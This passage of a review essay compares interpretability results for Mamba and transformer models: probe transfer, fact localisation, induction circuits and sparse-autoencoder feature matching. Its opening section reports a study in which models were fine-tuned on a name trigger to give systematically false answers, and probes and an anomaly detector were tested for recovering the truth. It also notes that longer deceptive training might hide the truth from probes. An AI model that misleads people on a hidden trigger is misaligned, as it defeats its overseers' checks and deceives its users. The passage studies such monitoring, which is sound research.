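The third test is more relevant to safety. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned eleven versions of Mamba and eleven of BTLM, each on its own binary classification task. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". The researchers then trained probes to identify the correct answer on easy Alice questions and tested them on hard Bob questions.

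The score is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. According to the earlier version of the paper, its transfer tests count only questions on which Alice's and Bob's answers differ. On those questions, a probe that tracked the model's false output would score close to 0. The researchers also built a detector that flags unusual activations and tested whether it could tell hard Bob questions from hard Alice questions.

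| Probe method | Correct answer, Mamba | Correct answer, transformer | Detector, Mamba | Detector, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression on paired answers | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

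The probes did better on Mamba and the detector did better on the transformer, but with only one base model of each kind, neither gap is strong evidence about the architectures. The more important result is that both models still represented the correct answer after being trained to give a false one, so a finding transferred as well as a method. However, the training was light and adjusted only a small set of added weights. A model trained for a long time to mislead people might keep less of the truth in readable form.

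### Facts and names

Paulo and colleagues did not look for circuits. Arnab Sen Sharma and colleagues came closer in 2024, when they adapted the ROME method from GPT models to Mamba. ROME uses activation patching to find where a model recalls a fact, such as which city a landmark is in, and then rewrites the fact with a small change to one weight matrix. Jiang and Zhang report in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) that Sharma and colleagues located facts in state-space layers in the middle of the network. In GPT models, ROME had located facts in the MLPs of the middle layers. The facts were therefore at a similar depth in both architectures but in different components, because Mamba has no separate MLPs.

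*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* claims that facts are concentrated in fewer places in Mamba than in a transformer. The researchers disabled selected activation dimensions in Mamba-130M and GPT-2 and measured perplexity on nine kinds of fact. Perplexity rose for all nine in Mamba, by 46% for continents up to 475% for capitals, but fell for seven of them in GPT-2.

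Destroying knowledge shouldn't make facts easier to predict, so the GPT-2 test probably missed the dimensions GPT-2 uses for those facts. The dimensions selected in Mamba aren't specific to particular facts either. In every reported layer except the last, the dimensions selected for two facts of the same kind overlapped little or no more than those selected for facts of different kinds.

Another well-studied task is to complete a passage such as "Then, Brandon and Mark went to the hospital. Mark gave a computer to" with the right name, "Brandon". In 2022, researchers worked out a circuit for this task in GPT-2. Danielle Ensign and Adrià Garriga-Alonso adapted that analysis to Mamba. They also adapted an automatic search that estimates how much each connection matters at each position.

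*Towards Universality* also includes an early look at this task. The researchers replaced the inputs to Mamba's state, one layer and position at a time, with inputs from a sentence containing other names. This affected the answer only at the token right after a name, not at the name itself.

### Induction without attention heads

In a transformer's induction circuit, one attention head copies information about each token to the token after it. A head in a later layer uses this to find what followed the current token the last time it appeared. Mamba has no attention heads, but it can also continue a repeated pattern, and its induction circuit has the same one-token delay.

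The researchers gave Mamba-130M random sequences in which a token A was followed by B, and A later appeared again. They ran the model on each sequence twice, once unchanged and once with a different token in place of B. They then copied selected activations from the second run into the first, let the change spread only along chosen connections, and measured how far the model's score for B fell. If all other scores stay the same, a drop of 9 in B's score divides the odds of B against any other token by about 8,000.

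The researchers first replaced each layer's state just before the second A. Replacing the state of layer 17, out of 24, lowered the score by 8 to 10. The next largest drop from replacing a layer's state was 0.7 to 2, and most other layers made little difference. The researchers then traced what had gone into layer 17's state. Replacing the input at B's position had no effect, but replacing the input one position later lowered the score by 9 to 17.

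The cause is the four-token convolution before the recurrence. Suppose a novel contains "Mrs Dalloway said". When Mamba reaches "said", the convolution combines "Mrs" and "Dalloway", and the layer writes the pair into its state. When "Mrs" appears again, the layer reads the state and "Dalloway" becomes more likely. Corrupting either word before the convolution removed most of the effect. The design doesn't require the delay, since the convolution already has both words when it reaches "Dalloway", and the researchers don't know why Mamba stores the pair one token later.

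*Towards Universality* concludes that the two architectures implement the same algorithm. This is a fair description of the steps, since both store a token together with its predecessor and look it up by the predecessor. But the parts that carry out these steps are quite different. A transformer needs two attention layers, while Mamba seems to do most of this inside one layer. The delay can also mislead researchers who are used to transformers. Someone who patched Mamba's state only at B's position would find no effect and might conclude that Mamba never stored B.

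There is some disagreement about how readily Mamba performs induction. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* states that Mamba needs longer contexts than a transformer before induction appears. But it bases this on how similar the states are at matching positions and how large they grow, without intervening on the model. The patching experiment is better evidence because it does intervene, and it found a strong effect after a single repetition only eight tokens later.

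### Matching features one by one

*Towards Universality* also compared features, in Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the residual stream after every layer of both models. They ran both models on the same million tokens and recorded how active each feature was at each token. For every Pythia feature *i*, they searched all layers of Mamba for the feature *j* whose activity was most closely correlated with it:

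*ρ*ᵢ = maxⱼ corr(*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ),

where *v* is a feature's list of activations. Among more than half a million candidates, the best match will look fairly good by chance, so they repeated the search with random features, which gave averages below 0.2.

A perfect match isn't realistic either, because training is partly random. They therefore also compared Pythia with a second Pythia trained from a different random start, and with itself using a newly trained autoencoder. They repeated the study with models of 2.8 billion weights, using another version of Pythia as the second transformer.

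| Pythia's features matched against | Average best correlation, small models | Average best correlation, 2.8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.681 | 0.792 |
| Another Pythia | 0.725 | 0.847 |
| The same Pythia, new autoencoder | 0.806 | 0.878 |

In the small models, changing the random start alone lowered the average by 0.081, and changing the architecture as well lowered it by another 0.044. In the larger models, the architecture accounted for the larger drop, 0.055, compared with 0.031 for the other Pythia. The architecture therefore makes a small difference in both cases, but it isn't clear that it always matters less than retraining.

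More than half of Pythia's features had a Mamba counterpart with a correlation above 0.7, and more than a quarter had one above 0.95. Matching features also tended to lie at the same relative depth. The researchers found no feature they could confidently call specific to one architecture. But they point out that such a feature would be hard to identify with their measure, because two features for the same complex idea can differ in how strongly they respond to particular examples.

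The best matches are mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a prefix. A feature for the word "in" depends only on the current token, which any network given the same tokens receives as input. Matches like these raise the average but are weak evidence that the networks compute in similar ways. Matches are weaker for complex features and in later layers, where most of the interesting computation should be.

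The researchers also tried RWKV. Mamba's features matched those in RWKV almost as well as those in Pythia, averaging 0.71 and 0.74 respectively. RWKV's features matched poorly with both models, averaging 0.55 with Mamba and 0.49 with Pythia. Since most of the other models' features had counterparts in RWKV, one possible explanation is that its autoencoder produced many meaningless features. A second autoencoder on RWKV would have helped to check this.

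### What counts as a match?

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, report much stronger agreement. They compared the middle layers of Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia, and call 99.98% of Mamba's features "aligned". They score a pair of features by dividing the number of tokens on which both are active by the number on which at least one is.

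The researchers count a score above 0.35 as aligned, but the best score for any feature was only 0.41. Even in the closest pair, both features were active on only 41% of the tokens where either was. The researchers chose the cut-off after seeing the scores, and they acknowledge that they had no random baseline. Nearly all 12,288 features score between 0.35 and 0.41, which is odd because the matches in *Towards Universality* ranged from below 0.2 to above 0.95. Features that are active very often could produce this pattern. Two unrelated features each active on 55% of tokens would score 0.38 by chance.

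The three features that fell below the cut-off mostly concern formatting, such as web addresses and the "External links" heading at the end of an article. One Mamba feature responded to several unrelated bits of formatting, while its nearest Pythia feature responded only to line breaks after a time in a table. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba has to combine such details because its state is small. But Pythia's autoencoder had 32,768 features and Mamba's had 12,288, and an autoencoder with more features tends to learn more specific ones, whatever the model's architecture.

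*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* seems to find the opposite. It reports an activation similarity of 0.78 between Mamba and transformer circuits, but a functional similarity of only 0.23, with just 5% of features transferable. Taken at face value, these numbers would be the most direct evidence that similar activations can come from different mechanisms. But the paper doesn't define the scores or explain what makes a feature transferable. It also describes its GPT-2 as trained on a small set of Wikipedia articles, while Mamba was trained on the Pile, so even a real difference could come from the data rather than the architecture.

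### A readable signature without a unique circuit

Jiang and Zhang's study of what they call the state sink is better evidence that activations can mislead. At boundary tokens, such as the start of a text or a new line, many of Mamba's units take an unusually large step, which overwrites much of the old state. They named it after the attention sink in transformers, but the cause is different, because Mamba's weights don't have to add up to 1.

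The researchers used a probe to find the channels that respond most specifically to the start of a text, then disabled them. In the original 130-million-weight Mamba, this raised the prediction error just after the start by 3.76 nats more than disabling the same number of random channels. That corresponds to giving the correct token about a fortieth of the probability it gets when random channels are disabled.

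The method failed on Mamba-2, which groups its channels into heads and uses one step size per head. In the model with 2.7 billion weights, the probe picked about 5% of the heads, and disabling them did serious damage. But disabling another set, which shared only 13 of its 254 heads with the first, also did serious damage. A larger group of heads responded to both the start of a text and new lines, yet disabling them did not reproduce the effects of disabling the first set. Changing the step size, which the probe reads, raised the error by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing the same heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats.

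Mamba-2 found a hidden item in a text of 1,024 tokens in all 30 trials, but in none with the specialist heads disabled. The probe's heads therefore aren't the only important ones, but the experiment doesn't show that Mamba-2 has several independent circuits for the same job. Two sets of heads that each impair retrieval when disabled could both belong to one larger circuit.

Jiang and Zhang didn't find a comparable pattern in four Pythia models, and they suspect the shared step size is responsible. If so, a result from the original Mamba may not hold in its direct successor, just as a result from one type of attention may not hold in another.

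### Shared data or a blunt measure?

Nagaraj and colleagues conclude that the statistics of language affect which concepts a model learns far more than architecture does. *Towards Universality* supports a weaker version of this claim, as it found that most of Pythia's features matched features in Mamba about as closely as they matched features in another Pythia model.

But none of these comparisons varied the training data while keeping the architecture the same, so they can't show that the data are responsible. Mamba and Pythia also share much of their architecture, including the additive residual stream and a deep stack of similar layers. If the data were decisive, two transformers trained on very different text should match less well than Mamba and Pythia do. One could test whether the shared parts of the design matter by training an older recurrent network, without a residual stream,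 on the Pile.

The other reading is that the similarity measures miss differences in mechanism. This can happen because a correlation captures only when a feature is active. Even within Mamba, two groups of heads can respond alike and still have different effects. The induction circuits show that two networks can also reach the same result through different mechanisms.

These readings are compatible. The text and the task probably determine much of what a model represents, at least for simple features, while the architecture determines where and how the model computes it. The mechanistic account's claim that features recur therefore holds fairly well in models without attention. Its claim that circuits recur holds for induction only if a circuit is defined by its steps rather than its parts. Probes and steering vectors that use the residual stream should therefore transfer more reliably than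 a monitor built around a particular component.

All of this evidence comes from small models. The feature comparisons cover models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, the induction circuit comes from a model with 130 million, and the steering experiments stop at 7 billion. None of these studies analyzes a large hybrid. Paulo and colleagues excluded StripedHyena, a hybrid with 7 billion weights, because it contains attention. Ling 2.5 has about a trillion weights, more than a hundred times as many as any model tested here. Because it kept some attention layers, it could perform induction with those layers, with its other layers, or with both.
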